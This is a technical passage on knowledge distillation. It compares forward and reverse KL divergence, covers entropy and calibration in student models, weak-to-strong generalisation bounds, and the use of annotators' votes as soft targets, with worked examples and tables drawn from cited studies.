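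When the teacher is nearly uniform, every suitably scaled divergence between forward and reverse KL reduces to the same least-squares problem, so the direction makes no difference. The student's entropy falls short of the maximum, log K, by a fraction h/n of the teacher's shortfall, where h is the length of the input vectors and n is the number of inputs. With the default sizes, this fraction is 1/16 and the student is almost uniform. This calculation does not predict where the switch from lower to higher entropy happens.

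### Tests on language models

In pretraining, a language model learns from hard labels, the actual next word at each position, so the entropy identity predicts that its average entropy equals its average training loss. Zucchet and Linderman tested this on OLMo 2, a family of open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and on eight Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They averaged over about two million words and word fragments per model and found close agreement in both families, although developers usually stop pretraining before the loss has fully converged. Because the prediction has no adjustable constant, this agreement is strong evidence for it. Larger models had lower losses and, as predicted, lower entropy.

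Pythia's developers trained it on a single pass through its data, so its training loss should be close to its loss on new text of the same kind, and T = 1 should be nearly right on unseen text too. The same reasoning doesn't apply to an image classifier trained on every picture hundreds of times, because its training loss may be well below its loss on new pictures.

Finetuning on example answers also uses forward KL, yet it lowered OLMo 2's entropy on all the data examined. This is consistent with the identity, which compares the student with its target, not with its own earlier state. The finetuning answers are more predictable than web text. After finetuning, entropy and loss matched on the finetuning data but no longer on the pretraining data.

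Distilling one language model into another also involves choosing which model writes the text on which the two are compared. The student writes it in on-policy distillation, and the teacher writes it in off-policy distillation. Developers often derive their loss from the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over whole texts, which averages over texts written by the model in the first argument. In this derivation, reverse KL uses the student's text and forward KL uses the teacher's. A loss computed word by word can use either direction with either model's text.

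Zucchet and Linderman therefore varied the direction and the source of the text separately. They used mathematics problems to distill three instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, into a base model with 0.6 billion. Forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it, with every teacher and both sources of text. Training on the student's own text raised entropy slightly, by a third to a half as much as the direction changed it. The low entropy that people associate with on-policy distillation thus comes mainly from reverse KL.

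The experiment ran each of the twelve combinations only once. The number format was also too coarse to register the small updates to the normalisation settings that control the scale of the logits, so these runs cannot test the entropy identity itself. The accuracy figures depend on the sampling temperature. At temperature 1, students trained with forward KL did worse than the untrained student. At 0.6, all twelve trained students beat it, solving 43.00% to 46.27% of test problems against its 42.87%. A high-entropy student is more likely to pick a wrong word somewhere in a long solution, and a lower sampling temperature reduces that risk.

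### Jensen–Shannon mixtures and entropy collapse

The generalised Jensen–Shannon divergence, a common way to interpolate between the two directions, compares both distributions with their mixture m = λt + (1 − λ)q:

JS_λ = λ · KL(t || m) + (1 − λ) · KL(q || m)

JS_λ divided by λ approaches forward KL as λ approaches 0, and JS_λ divided by 1 − λ approaches reverse KL as λ approaches 1. For the dog picture, with t = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), q = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and λ = 0.5, the mixture m is (0.6, 0.25, 0.15) and JS_λ is 0.022. This is about a quarter of either KL divergence, because near the optimum JS_λ is roughly λ(1 − λ) times as large. A loss that adds JS_λ to a hard-label term has to account for this smaller scale. However, JS_λ stays finite when the target contains zeros, since m is at least (1 − λ)q.

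Early in training, the student's entropy in the toy model fell smoothly as λ rose from 0 to 1. At convergence, it dropped abruptly at a value of λ that depended on the difficulty of the task. The same λ can therefore have different effects in short and long runs.

The direction matters most in self-distillation, where the teacher is the student with extra information in its input. Zucchet and Linderman trained Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, on multiple-choice chemistry questions. The teacher was also given one of the student's successful answers, which made it more confident than the student. Training passes this confidence to the student, so the next teacher, built from that student, starts with lower entropy. The entropy collapsed with reverse KL. It also collapsed when the teacher was always the latest version of the student, but not when the teacher was a moving average of past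 versions.

One study trained a smaller model on grade-school mathematics problems for 500 steps at five values of λ. Only pure forward KL left the model with more entropy than it had at the start. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, reverse KL did worse than no training, while settings closer to forward KL still improved the model at three times that rate. As long as entropy did not collapse, accuracy differed by only a few percentage points between settings. The study also notes that a paper by Shenfeld and colleagues reports using reverse KL, but the paper's code computes forward KL.

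### When the metric favours forward KL

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured how a student language model's loss depends on its size, its teacher's size and the training data. One comparison of forward and reverse KL used a teacher with 1.82 billion parameters and students with 546 million. The student's cross-entropy on real text was 2.42 with forward KL and 2.70 with reverse KL, a large gap that makes perplexity 32% higher with reverse KL. Busbridge and colleagues recommend forward KL on this evidence and write that it "consistently outperforms" reverse KL, but the comparison covers only one pair of model sizes.

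The metric itself favours forward KL. Cross-entropy on real text is the data's entropy plus KL(data || q), a forward KL with the data as the target. If the teacher's probabilities were those of the data, forward KL training would minimise exactly the quantity that the test measures. The first pair of targets in the table above shows how much this can matter. Suppose those targets are both the teacher's outputs and the true probabilities, and the student cannot tell the two inputs apart:

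| Student trained with | Cross-entropy on the data | Reverse KL to the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.950 | 0.466 |
| Reverse KL | 1.094 | 0.322 |

Each student does better than the other on its own criterion. The experiment is still informative for anyone who needs accurate word probabilities, because cross-entropy is the right measure for that purpose. It gives no evidence about the quality of the text the two students write, and it did not compare their entropy.

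Busbridge and colleagues also varied the temperature from 0.5 to 10 and found that T = 1 gave the lowest cross-entropy at every model size. They attribute this to the ambiguity of language, which the teacher's original probabilities represent best. The entropy identity suggests that T = 1 also helps because it fits the scale of the logits at the test temperature.

### Reverse KL with a weak teacher

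The strongest theoretical argument for reverse KL concerns unreliable teachers. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a large pretrained model learns from the labels of a smaller, less accurate model and ends up better than its teacher. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, argue that forward KL makes the student copy the teacher's mistakes on unlikely classes, while reverse KL concentrates on the teacher's confident predictions. Their general error bounds are the same for both directions, but one theorem applies only to reverse KL. Let p be the true probabilities, t the weak teacher's output, and q the output of the student that minimises the average reverse KL. Then

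average KL(p || q) ≤ average KL(p || t) − average KL(q || t)

The student is better than its teacher by at least the amount by which they disagree. The proof starts from an identity that holds for any three distributions:

KL(p || t) = KL(p || q) + KL(q || t) + Σ_k (p_k − q_k) log(q_k / t_k)

The last term is the rate at which reverse KL changes when q starts to move in a straight line towards p. If the student can move in that direction, the average rate cannot be negative, because q is already at the minimum. Dropping the term gives the theorem.

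The argument requires that the student be able to express the true probabilities and that the set of its possible outputs be convex. Convexity means that for any two settings of the student, some third setting gives the average of their probabilities on every input. Yao and colleagues say that this covers the class of all linear functions, which they compare to finetuning only the last layer.

In a classifier with a linear last layer, averaging the logits of two heads gives another linear head, but averaging their probabilities generally does not. For example, suppose a yes/no classifier has one feature x, and its two heads have logits 4x and 0. At x = 0, 1 and 2, their averaged probabilities are 0.5, 0.741 and 0.750, which correspond to logits of 0, 1.05 and 1.10. These logits do not lie on a straight line, so no linear head gives the average.

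The theorem can fail badly as a result. Suppose the student has a single weight w and no bias, so its logit is wx, and the data contain x = 1 and x = 3 equally often. The true probability of "yes" is 0.5 in both cases, which the student can express with w = 0. The teacher is overconfident and gives 0.9 and 0.96. Minimising each direction of KL over w gives:

| Model | "Yes" at x = 1 | "Yes" at x = 3 | Average KL(p \|\| model) | Average KL(model \|\| p) |
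|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak teacher | 0.900 | 0.960 | 0.724 | 0.447 |
| Student, forward KL (w = 1.48) | 0.815 | 0.988 | 0.897 | 0.422 |
| Student, reverse KL (w = 2.00) | 0.881 | 0.998 | 1.370 | 0.502 |

If the theorem applied, the reverse-KL student's error in the fourth column would be at most 0.707. It is almost twice that and much larger than the teacher's, because reverse KL corrects confident errors only weakly. At x = 3 the student is more confident than its teacher, but the reverse KL gradient there contains the factor q(1 − q), which is about 0.002, so the example barely reduces the weight.

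A linear softmax head in fact gives a guarantee for forward KL, by the mirror image of the proof. When only the last layer trains, a stationary point of forward KL makes the average of Σ_k (q_k − t_k) v_k zero for every v that is linear in the features. If the head can express the true probabilities, log(q_k / p_k) is such a v, up to a constant that cancels. This gives an equality:

average KL(q || p) = average KL(t || p) − average KL(t || q)

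In the table, 0.447 minus a disagreement of 0.025 gives the forward-KL student's 0.422. The student always improves on its teacher by this measure, but the measure averages under the model's output distribution instead of the true one. The forward-KL student in the example is also worse than its teacher by the usual measure, cross-entropy against the truth. The set of outputs the student can produce therefore determines which direction has a guarantee, and here neither direction guarantees a lower cross-entropy.

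Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, independently proved essentially the same theorem and acknowledged that the strong model's class may not be convex in most practical cases. To address this, they replace the single head with a weighted average of the probabilities from k separate heads, which adds an error term to their bound that vanishes as k grows. In experiments on text and images, they found that with about 100 heads, the strong model's improvement closely followed its disagreement with the teacher. This supports the theorem for a model with a much larger output layer than usual.

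#### Results on classification tasks

Yao and colleagues tested ordinary heads on two datasets of paired chatbot answers, one about harmlessness and one about helpfulness, where the model has to recognise which answer people preferred. For each dataset, the weak model labelled 4,000 pairs, the strong model trained on them for one pass, and another 4,000 pairs served as the test. Four sizes of GPT-2 gave six combinations of a weak teacher and a stronger student per dataset, or twelve in all, and each was repeated three times. Reverse KL gave higher accuracy than forward KL in all twelve. Reverse cross-entropy matched or beat ordinary cross-entropy in ten.

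Across four sizes of Pythia, the reverse losses did better in only seven of twelve settings, about what chance would produce. Yao and colleagues suggest that Pythia teachers are better and make fewer errors on the wrong classes, so reverse KL has less to correct.

That explanation does not fit the tasks well. Each task has only two classes, so the teacher supplies one number per pair and cannot misjudge the proportions among several wrong classes. Reverse KL instead changes the weight of each example. Its gradient on the logit is q(1 − q) times the gap between the student's and the teacher's logits, where forward KL has q − t. A teacher that contradicts an already confident student therefore has less effect on it. This could help a strong model with a weak teacher, for the same reason that clipped reverse cross-entropy helps with wrong labels. The experiments measured accuracy and not calibration,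 so they do not show whether these students' confidence was justified.

The theoretical result for reverse cross-entropy is weaker still. Yao and colleagues call the log K term in its bound negligible for two classes, but log 2 = 0.693 is the cross-entropy of a model that always predicts 50%, so the bound is no better than that unless the student's disagreement with the teacher exceeds the teacher's own cross-entropy. They acknowledge other limits, including their use of small models and the possibility that reverse KL amplifies the errors of a very noisy teacher.

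The later *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias–Variance Decomposition* (2026) relates the student's expected gain over the teacher to the expected disagreement between the two models, without assuming convexity. It concludes that a student with lower entropy is more likely to surpass its teacher, and finds reverse cross-entropy less sensitive than ordinary cross-entropy to the teacher's uncertainty. Lowering the student's entropy makes sense when the teacher is uncertain because it is weak, but it makes the student's probabilities wrong when the uncertainty reflects real ambiguity in the data.

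### Mixing the two directions

*Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Jin, Min and colleagues, 2026) combines the two directions to try to limit the harm from each. On competition mathematics, a teacher with 8 billion parameters had an entropy of at least 1.0 at 18.5% of the words it wrote, compared with only 6.8% for a distilled student with 1.7 billion. The method uses reverse KL throughout the student's own text and adds forward KL, over the teacher's 16 most likely words, wherever the teacher's entropy exceeds 0.8.

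Jin and colleagues support this with a toy experiment in which a student with 80 classes learns from a fixed teacher. The student's top class changed about 7 times during training with a confident teacher and 84 times with an uncertain one. They attribute the instability to reverse KL, but the student learned from one sampled class at a time and could sample only from its own top ten. The exact reverse KL gradient has no sampling noise, so the experiment does not show whether the instability came from reverse KL itself or from the way they estimated it.

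Averaged over six sets of mathematics problems, the method raised accuracy per attempt by 1.16, 0.99 and 1.80 percentage points for students with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts rose by 1.37, 2.39 and 5.05 points. The larger gains over several attempts are consistent with the students keeping more of the teacher's variety.

Li, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reverse KL as Adaptive Entropy Distillation*, leave forward KL out and reweight the two parts of reverse KL instead:

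w · H(q, t) − (1 − w) · H(q)

With w = 0.5, the loss is half of ordinary reverse KL. For other weights, the output that minimizes it is the teacher's distribution at temperature (1 − w)/w, so w below 0.5 flattens the target and w above 0.5 sharpens it. They set w = 1 − H(t)/log K at each position to make the student imitate a confident teacher more strongly than an uncertain one. The temperature is then H(t) / (log K − H(t)).

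For the dog picture, where H(t) = 0.802 and log K = 1.099, this temperature is 2.7 and the target flattens to about (0.47, 0.30, 0.23). For a language model, the formula usually sharpens the target instead. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257, so log K is 10.8. The temperature is then below 1 unless the teacher's entropy exceeds 5.4, the entropy of about 224 equally likely words. If the teacher gives two words 60% and 40%, the temperature is 0.07 and the best output gives the first word 99.8%. However, Li and colleagues report that their students generally matched the teacher's entropy better than students trained with other methods, which suggests that training stopped well short of this optimum.

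They also compared several methods on five sets of instructions, scoring each answer by its overlap with a reference text. The table gives the average score for three pairs of models.

| Method | GPT-2 student | TinyLLaMA student | Qwen3 student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuning without a teacher's probabilities | 15.10 | 21.96 | 26.94 |
| Reverse KL | 18.09 | 23.96 | 28.41 |
| Adaptive KL, both directions | 18.04 | 23.22 | 29.22 |
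| ToDi, both directions | 17.47 | 23.28 | 28.86 |
| Reverse KL plus forward KL at uncertain positions | 19.96 | 21.18 | 26.31 |
| Reweighted reverse KL | 21.59 | 25.70 | 29.55 |

None of the three methods that mix directions beats plain reverse KL on all three students. The method of Jin and colleagues is well ahead of reverse KL on GPT-2 but falls below finetuning without a teacher on the other two students. Its gains on mathematics are on a different task with a different measure. Scoring by overlap with a single reference answer gives a student no credit for spreading probability over several good answers.

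## Calibration depends on where the targets come from

A student that matches its target exactly has the same confidence as the target, whether it was trained with forward or reverse KL. Minimising forward KL calibrates a model to the source of its targets, so its probabilities agree with real outcomes only if that source is right on average.

### Proper scoring rules

A loss is a proper scoring rule if predicting the true probabilities minimises the expected loss, and strictly proper if no other prediction does as well. Suppose an event has probability 0.7 and the model gives it probability q. The expected cross-entropy, −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q), is lowest at q = 0.7. The expected squared error, 0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q², is also lowest there, and summing the squared error over the classes gives the Brier score. The expected absolute error, 0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q = 0.7 − 0.4q, is lowest at q = 1,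 so absolute error is not a proper scoring rule. With two classes, the clipped reverse cross-entropy for noisy labels is a multiple of the absolute error, so its expected value is also lowest at q = 1.

A model minimizes forward KL by outputting the average of the targets over inputs it cannot tell apart, so it can be well calibrated even when individual targets are wrong, as long as their errors cancel. Suppose the true probability of "dog" is 0.7 for two pictures, and a teacher gives 0.9 on one and 0.5 on the other. A student that cannot tell the pictures apart learns to output 0.7 for both and is better calibrated than its teacher. If the teacher gives 0.9 on both, the errors do not cancel and the student learns 0.9.

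This argument can fail for a model that cannot express the true probabilities. Logistic regression can be such a model, though the user guide of scikit-learn, a Python library, describes it as well calibrated by default because it minimises cross-entropy. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample with one feature x and two equally common classes. Class 0 is spread evenly from −3 to 1, and class 1 from −1 to 3. The true probability of class 1 is 0 below −1, 0.5 between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve, and the best one has a logit of about 1.45x. It gives class 1 a probability of 0.79 at x = 0.9, where the true probability is 0.5, and 0.90 at x = 1.5, where the true probability is 1. The overconfidence in the middle balances the underconfidence at the edges, so the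 entropy identity holds and no temperature would lower the loss. A model that always predicted 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated here but would have a higher loss.

A model can thus be calibrated without predicting the true probabilities, but a low loss does not guarantee calibration. Błasiok and colleagues prove that, for any strictly proper loss, a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no function applied to its final predictions would lower the expected loss. If the event happens for 80% of the inputs to which a model gives 0.8, then 0.8 is already the best single prediction for that group. If it happens for 60%, replacing 0.8 with 0.6 lowers the loss. Logistic regression fails this test because it cannot compute the step function that would correct its predictions. A decision tree can always change the probability at a leaf, so training it on a proper loss should remove such errors.

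A neural network cannot apply arbitrary functions to its own output either, so they also prove an approximate version. It allows only corrections whose size changes no faster than the prediction itself. For squared error, the square of the calibration error is at most the loss that the best such correction would save. If that saving is 0.0001, the error is at most 0.01. (The error in the theorem is a smoothed measure without bins, not the ECE.)

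Błasiok and colleagues use this result to explain why many large networks are well calibrated without any adjustment. A few extra layers could compute the correction, so a well-trained network should already include it. They offer this argument as a heuristic. It concerns the loss on new data, so it fits language models trained on each text once better than image classifiers that memorise a small training set. Their theorems cover yes/no labels and assume unlimited data.

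### What a student inherits from its teacher

Suppose a teacher gives its top class a probability of 0.99 on a group of pictures, and is right on 80% of them. A student that learns only from this teacher, and fits it well, also predicts 0.99. If the true labels get equal weight at T = 1, the optimal prediction becomes the average target, 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.895. Lowering it to 0.81 would take a weight of about 95% on the labels, leaving only about 5% on the teacher.

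The calculation assumes that the teacher makes as many mistakes on the student's training pictures as on new ones. True labels can correct the teacher only on data it has not memorised, but often both models learn from the same pictures, and the teacher is right on nearly all of them. The labels then almost always match the teacher's top class, and adding them raises the optimum from 0.99 to about 0.995.

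Huang's doctoral thesis, *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026), compares the confidence and accuracy of a large teacher and a small student, and concludes that distillation does not necessarily transfer calibration. In *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026), which distils image classifiers with mixup, the student of a well-calibrated teacher closely matched the teacher's accuracy and calibration. The student of an accurate but overconfident teacher was better calibrated than the teacher, at about the same accuracy. The paper attributes this improvement to mixup acting as a regulariser, but it compares only a few teacher-student pairs.

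Wang, Deng and Yang (2026), in *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, used soft targets from poorly calibrated language models. They asked the models to score texts on 14 qualities, such as politeness, and to state how likely each score was to be close to the human rating. For the eight models they tested, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy ranged from 0.34 to 0.54. They turned each score and its stated confidence into a soft target, then trained a much smaller text classifier on these targets. On average, this cut the ECE by 43.2% and the Brier score by 34.0%. Part of the improvement may come from the classifier averaging the targets of texts it cannot tell apart, but averaging would not remove a constant bias, and more than half of the original ECE remained.

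### The teacher's top choice as a target

Storing only the teacher's top class discards the teacher's uncertainty. An output of (0.6, 0.4) becomes (1, 0), and a student that fits this target assigns probability 1 to a class that, if the teacher is calibrated, is wrong 40% of the time. Drawing a class at random from the teacher's output avoids this problem because the drawn labels average to the teacher's probabilities. Adding more examples doesn't correct the error from using the top class.

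Busbridge and colleagues measured the consequences for language models. Their seven teachers had an ECE of only 0.4% to 0.6% on the next word, so the students had little miscalibration to inherit. The researchers trained students with 198 million parameters on either the teacher's full distribution or its top choice alone, first with about 20 tokens (words and word fragments) per parameter and then with 128 billion tokens in total. They measured each student's calibration against both the real next word and the teacher's top choice.

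| Student learns from | Checked against the real next word | Checked against the teacher's top choice |
|---|---|---|
| Full distribution | Calibrated, and better with more text | Underconfident, and worse with more text |
| Top choice only | Overconfident, and worse with more text | Calibrated, and better with more text |

More training text brings a student closer to its target, so it improves calibration only when calibration is measured against that same target. The underconfidence in the table is harmless. A student that copies a teacher output of (0.6, 0.4) has a confidence of 0.6, but its prediction always matches the teacher's top choice, so it is measured as underconfident.

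Students of larger teachers were also less confident than their teachers on the predictions where the students' own confidence was low. Both models can still be calibrated. If a teacher is correctly 95% sure of one word and 55% sure of another, a student that cannot tell the two cases apart gives 75% in both and is right 75% of the time. With well-calibrated teachers, the true labels added little. The student's loss barely changed with the weight on the teacher when that weight was above 0.5, and a lower weight helped only when the teacher was particularly weak.

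### Choosing a teacher by its calibration

Better-calibrated teachers may also produce more accurate students. Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation*, distilled 17 pretrained teachers into two small networks on CIFAR-100. They measured each teacher's adaptive calibration error (ACE), which covers the probabilities of all classes, not only the top one, and puts the same number of predictions in each bin. The teacher's ACE explained most of the variation in student accuracy (R² of 0.92 and 0.90 for the two students), and more than the teacher's accuracy did (R² of 0.68 and 0.56).

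These correlations come from 17 ready-made networks that differ in design and size as well as calibration, so any property that tends to accompany a low ACE could be the cause. The figures also relate the teacher's calibration to the student's accuracy, not to the student's calibration. The relationship cannot hold for teachers in general. A teacher that gives each of the 100 classes a probability of 1% on every picture has a calibration error of zero, because each class makes up 1% of the test set, but it teaches the student nothing. This teacher would score poorly on log-loss or the Brier score on held-out data, since both measure how well a model separates the classes as well as how well it is calibrated.

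A stronger test is to change a teacher's calibration and nothing else. Kim and colleagues divided the teacher's logits by 1.5, which doesn't affect its accuracy. Standard distillation from the rescaled teacher improved student accuracy by 0.13 to 2.17 percentage points in 10 of 11 teacher-student pairs on CIFAR-100, and slightly reduced it in the eleventh. They report calibration for two of the pairs. The overconfidence columns give the part of the ECE that comes from bins where confidence exceeds accuracy.

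| Pair | Teacher's logits | Teacher's overconfidence | Teacher's ACE | Student's overconfidence | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet32x4 to ShuffleNetV1 | unchanged | 9.3% | 0.081 | 16.9% | 72.69% |
| | divided by 1.5 | 1.2% | 0.131 | 8.5% | 73.66% |
| WRN-40-2 to WRN-16-2 | unchanged | 11.2% | 0.100 | 11.1% | 75.33% |
| | divided by 1.5 | 2.4% | 0.089 | 2.9% | 75.85% |

In both pairs, the student's overconfidence fell along with the teacher's, which is direct evidence that students inherit it from their teachers. In the first pair, however, the student improved even though the teacher's ACE rose, so a lower teacher ACE, the measure used in the strong correlations, cannot explain that gain. The first student was also far more overconfident than its teacher, so part of its miscalibration came from something else.

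Dividing the teacher's logits by 1.5 also changes the student's optimum directly. The loss already softens both models at T = 4, so the teacher's total temperature becomes 6 while the student's stays at 4. By the ratio rule for unequal temperatures, the student's target logits shrink to two thirds of the teacher's. The experiment supports softer targets but does not separate the benefit of calibration from the benefit of softness. Students did well even when the teacher was somewhat underconfident. Kim and colleagues suggest that such a teacher offsets the hard labels in the loss, which push the student toward full confidence.

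They also describe an overconfident teacher as a mixture, (1 − k) times a calibrated distribution plus k times the hard label. If the loss gives the teacher a weight of λ and the hard label a weight of 1 − λ, the hard label's effective weight is 1 − λ + λk. A teacher that assigns 0.99 to the correct class when the calibrated probability is 0.80 has k = 0.95, so even with λ = 0.9 the hard label's effective weight is 95.5%. This holds only for pictures where the teacher's top class is correct. On the others, the extra weight goes to a wrong class.

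One temperature for all inputs cannot restore distinctions that the teacher never learned or has lost. In *Trust the Uncertain Teacher*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) therefore change the teacher's predictions before distillation. They finetune the teacher with a reward for entropy on examples where it is wrong or unsure. If its top class still differs from the label, they move some of that class's probability to the correct class. The amount is the smaller of half the top class's probability and 70% of the gap between the two classes' probabilities.

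Suppose a two-class teacher always gives its top class a probability of 0.99 but is right only 80% of the time. On its mistakes, the correction lowers 0.99 to 0.495, so the average target for its top class is 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.495 = 0.891. Giving the labels and the teacher's probabilities equal weight would produce about the same average. But the correction never raises the probability of the teacher's top class, so it can make the student underconfident. If a perfectly calibrated teacher gives its top class 0.6, the average target falls to 0.544. On five text-classification datasets, a four-layer student reached an average accuracy of 92.49% with the full method and 88.24% with ordinary distillation.

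### Annotators' votes as targets

Votes avoid a teacher's errors but introduce the annotators' own. Singh and colleagues compared training on votes with training on the majority label on three datasets, training only a small classification head on top of a frozen pretrained network. In ChaosNLI, 100 annotators per example judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. POPQUORN is the politeness dataset with 6.7 annotators per text. The third set is 1,103 CIFAR-10 pictures, chosen to cover the whole range of disagreement. The figures are averages over ten runs.

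| Dataset | Accuracy, majority label | Accuracy, votes | KL from votes, majority label | KL from votes, votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 pictures | 78.51% | 78.14% | 0.596 | 0.406 |
| ChaosNLI | 51.75% | 55.30% | 0.367 | 0.319 |
| POPQUORN | 52.00% | 51.98% | 0.430 | 0.361 |

Singh and colleagues report that the KL divergence fell by 32% on average, but by these figures it fell by 32% on the pictures, 13% on ChaosNLI and 16% on POPQUORN, an average of about 20%. Some reduction is unsurprising, since training on votes minimises this quantity. The accuracy results are more informative, because accuracy measures agreement with the majority label, and the models trained on votes were not significantly less accurate.

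The models trained on votes were also more uncertain on the examples that divided the annotators. The correlation between the model's entropy and the entropy of the annotators' votes rose from 0.353 to 0.493 on the pictures and from 0.130 to 0.284 on ChaosNLI. The correlation on ChaosNLI is still weak, even though that dataset has the most votes per example.

Repeated annotation replaces a hard label with a soft target, and it may also correct the label if most annotators disagree with the original one. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, separated the two effects using two sets of digit pictures. One set came from MNIST. The other contained synthetic digits that a neural network drew by blending two numerals, with soft targets supplied by another model. For each picture, an average of six people answered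 "yes", "no" or "unsure" for every digit from 0 to 9. In the main version of the targets, "unsure" counts half as much as "yes", so an annotator who answers "yes" to 1 and "unsure" to 7 contributes a probability of 0.67 for 1 and 0.33 for 7.

The new majority label differed from the original one for about 3% of the MNIST pictures and 33% of the synthetic ones. Pavlovic and colleagues trained the same networks on the original labels, on the new majority label and on the votes. They also divided the test pictures into those on which all annotators agreed and those on which they differed. For the small image network LeNet, the KL divergence from the votes was:

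| Training target | MNIST, unanimous | MNIST, disputed | Synthetic, unanimous | Synthetic, disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 0.178 | 2.214 | 0.529 | 1.612 |
| New majority label | 0.175 | 1.661 | 0.266 | 0.905 |
| Votes | 0.181 | 0.669 | 0.262 | 0.479 |

Using the votes as targets instead of the majority label cuts the divergence by about half or more on disputed pictures, but it doesn't help on unanimous ones, where the two targets nearly coincide. The accuracy gains follow a different pattern. On unanimous synthetic digits, correcting the labels raised LeNet's accuracy by 14.8 percentage points, and using the votes added another 4.0. On disputed MNIST pictures, the new majority labels changed accuracy very little, and using the votes added 2.9 points.

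The synthetic digits are also an extreme case of a classifier becoming calibrated to the source of its targets. LeNet trained on the model-generated soft targets agreed with those targets' top class on 88% of the disputed pictures, but with the human majority on only 56%. The uncertainty in the targets did not match that of people looking at the pictures. Pavlovic and colleagues conclude that, for simple digits and small networks, about six careful answers per picture are enough for large gains.

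### Calibrated to the majority or to the votes

When annotators disagree, calibration can refer to the majority label or to the answer of a randomly chosen annotator. Consider a hundred pictures like the dog picture, each with 70% of the votes for "dog". A model cannot be calibrated in both senses:

| Model's confidence in "dog" | Error against the majority label | Error against the votes |
|---|---|---|
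| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.29 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |

Leznik (2026), in *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)*, proposes a metric for yes/no questions whose labels are themselves probabilities. It keeps the bins of the ECE but replaces the fraction of positive outcomes with the average soft label:

SMECE = Σ_b (|S_b| / n) · |average prediction in S_b − average soft label in S_b|

Here S_b is the set of examples in bin b. With hard yes/no labels, the formula is the ordinary ECE. A model that reproduces every soft label has a SMECE of zero at any sample size. Leznik compared the two metrics on simulated data with known true probabilities. A model that output exactly those probabilities had an ECE of 0.1151 against labels rounded to 0 or 1, with both 500 and 10,000 examples.

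The rounding causes this failure, although Leznik attributes it to the ECE. If the labels are random draws from the true probabilities, the ECE of a perfect model shrinks to zero as the sample grows, as Leznik acknowledges. Leznik also argues that when the true probability is 0.51, the ECE is lower for a model that predicts 0.99 than for one that predicts 0.51. This is barely true with one example per bin, where the expected errors are 0.49 for the first model and 0.50 for the second. With 100 examples in the bin, the second model has the lower expected error, about 0.04 compared with 0.48.

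Like the ECE, SMECE compares averages within bins, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. If a model predicts 0.7 for two pictures with vote shares of 0.9 and 0.5, its SMECE is zero, although each prediction is off by 0.2. The Brier score and KL divergence both penalize these errors.

The choice of label also matters for temperature scaling, which normally fits T to hard labels. Suppose an overconfident model gives the dog picture (0.907, 0.074, 0.019), which is the target (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) with its logits doubled. Fitting T to the votes gives T = 2 and recovers the target. Fitting T to the majority label "dog" pushes T towards zero, as happens on any validation set where the model makes no mistakes. In a full dataset, the model's mistakes push T back up, but it remains lower than the value fitted to the votes. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues,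 2026) proves this under simplifying assumptions and reports T = 2.03 with majority labels and T = 3.18 with the votes for a 50-layer network on CIFAR-10.

They fitted each temperature on half of the data and measured the ECE on the other half. The reference labels were random draws from the votes:

| Model and data | No scaling | T fitted to majority labels | T fitted to all votes | T fitted to one vote per example |
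|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 votes | 4.97% | 4.29% | 1.51% | 1.45% |
| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-10 votes | 4.99% | 4.48% | 0.85% | 0.81% |
| RoBERTa-Large, ChaosNLI | 27.79% | 10.55% | 3.22% | 2.82% |
| DeBERTa-v3, ChaosNLI | 35.97% | 11.63% | 3.45% | 3.20% |

A more flexible method did not make up for fitting to majority labels. With a full matrix of weights fitted to those labels, the ResNet-50 had an ECE of 4.46%, slightly worse than with a single temperature. Fitting the same matrix to the votes reduced the ECE to 1.25%.

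An ordinary dataset with a single label per example, each from a randomly chosen annotator, works as well for calibration to the votes as a dataset that keeps every vote. The bias arises when a developer collects several votes per example and keeps only the most common label.

Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, found that the temperature fitted to hard labels was too low to match annotators' votes in all nine combinations of model and data. The temperature fitted to votes was 1.26 to 3.48 times as high. Using the hard-label temperature worsened the Brier score against the votes by 0.079 on average for language data and by 0.003 for images, where annotators disagree less.

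The language figure probably overstates the effect of the labels. Dogah fitted the hard-label temperature on a separate validation set and the vote temperature on half of the test set, so the data differed as well as the labels. In five of the six language combinations, the vote temperature also had the lower ECE against the majority label. If only the labels differed, the hard-label temperature should have had the lower ECE there. Tao and colleagues used the same examples for both fits, so their comparison isolates the effect of the labels better.

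### Ambiguity or error

All these results treat the votes as the correct target, but votes may record mistakes. Suppose a picture has one correct answer out of two, and each annotator independently gets it right 80% of the time. A model trained on the vote shares learns to give the correct answer a probability of 0.80, however many annotators vote. The majority of seven annotators is right 96.7% of the time, so a model trained on majority labels learns a probability of 0.967. When there is a definite answer and annotators err independently, the majority label is the better target, and the soft target makes the model underconfident. If most annotators share a mistake, both targets are wrong.

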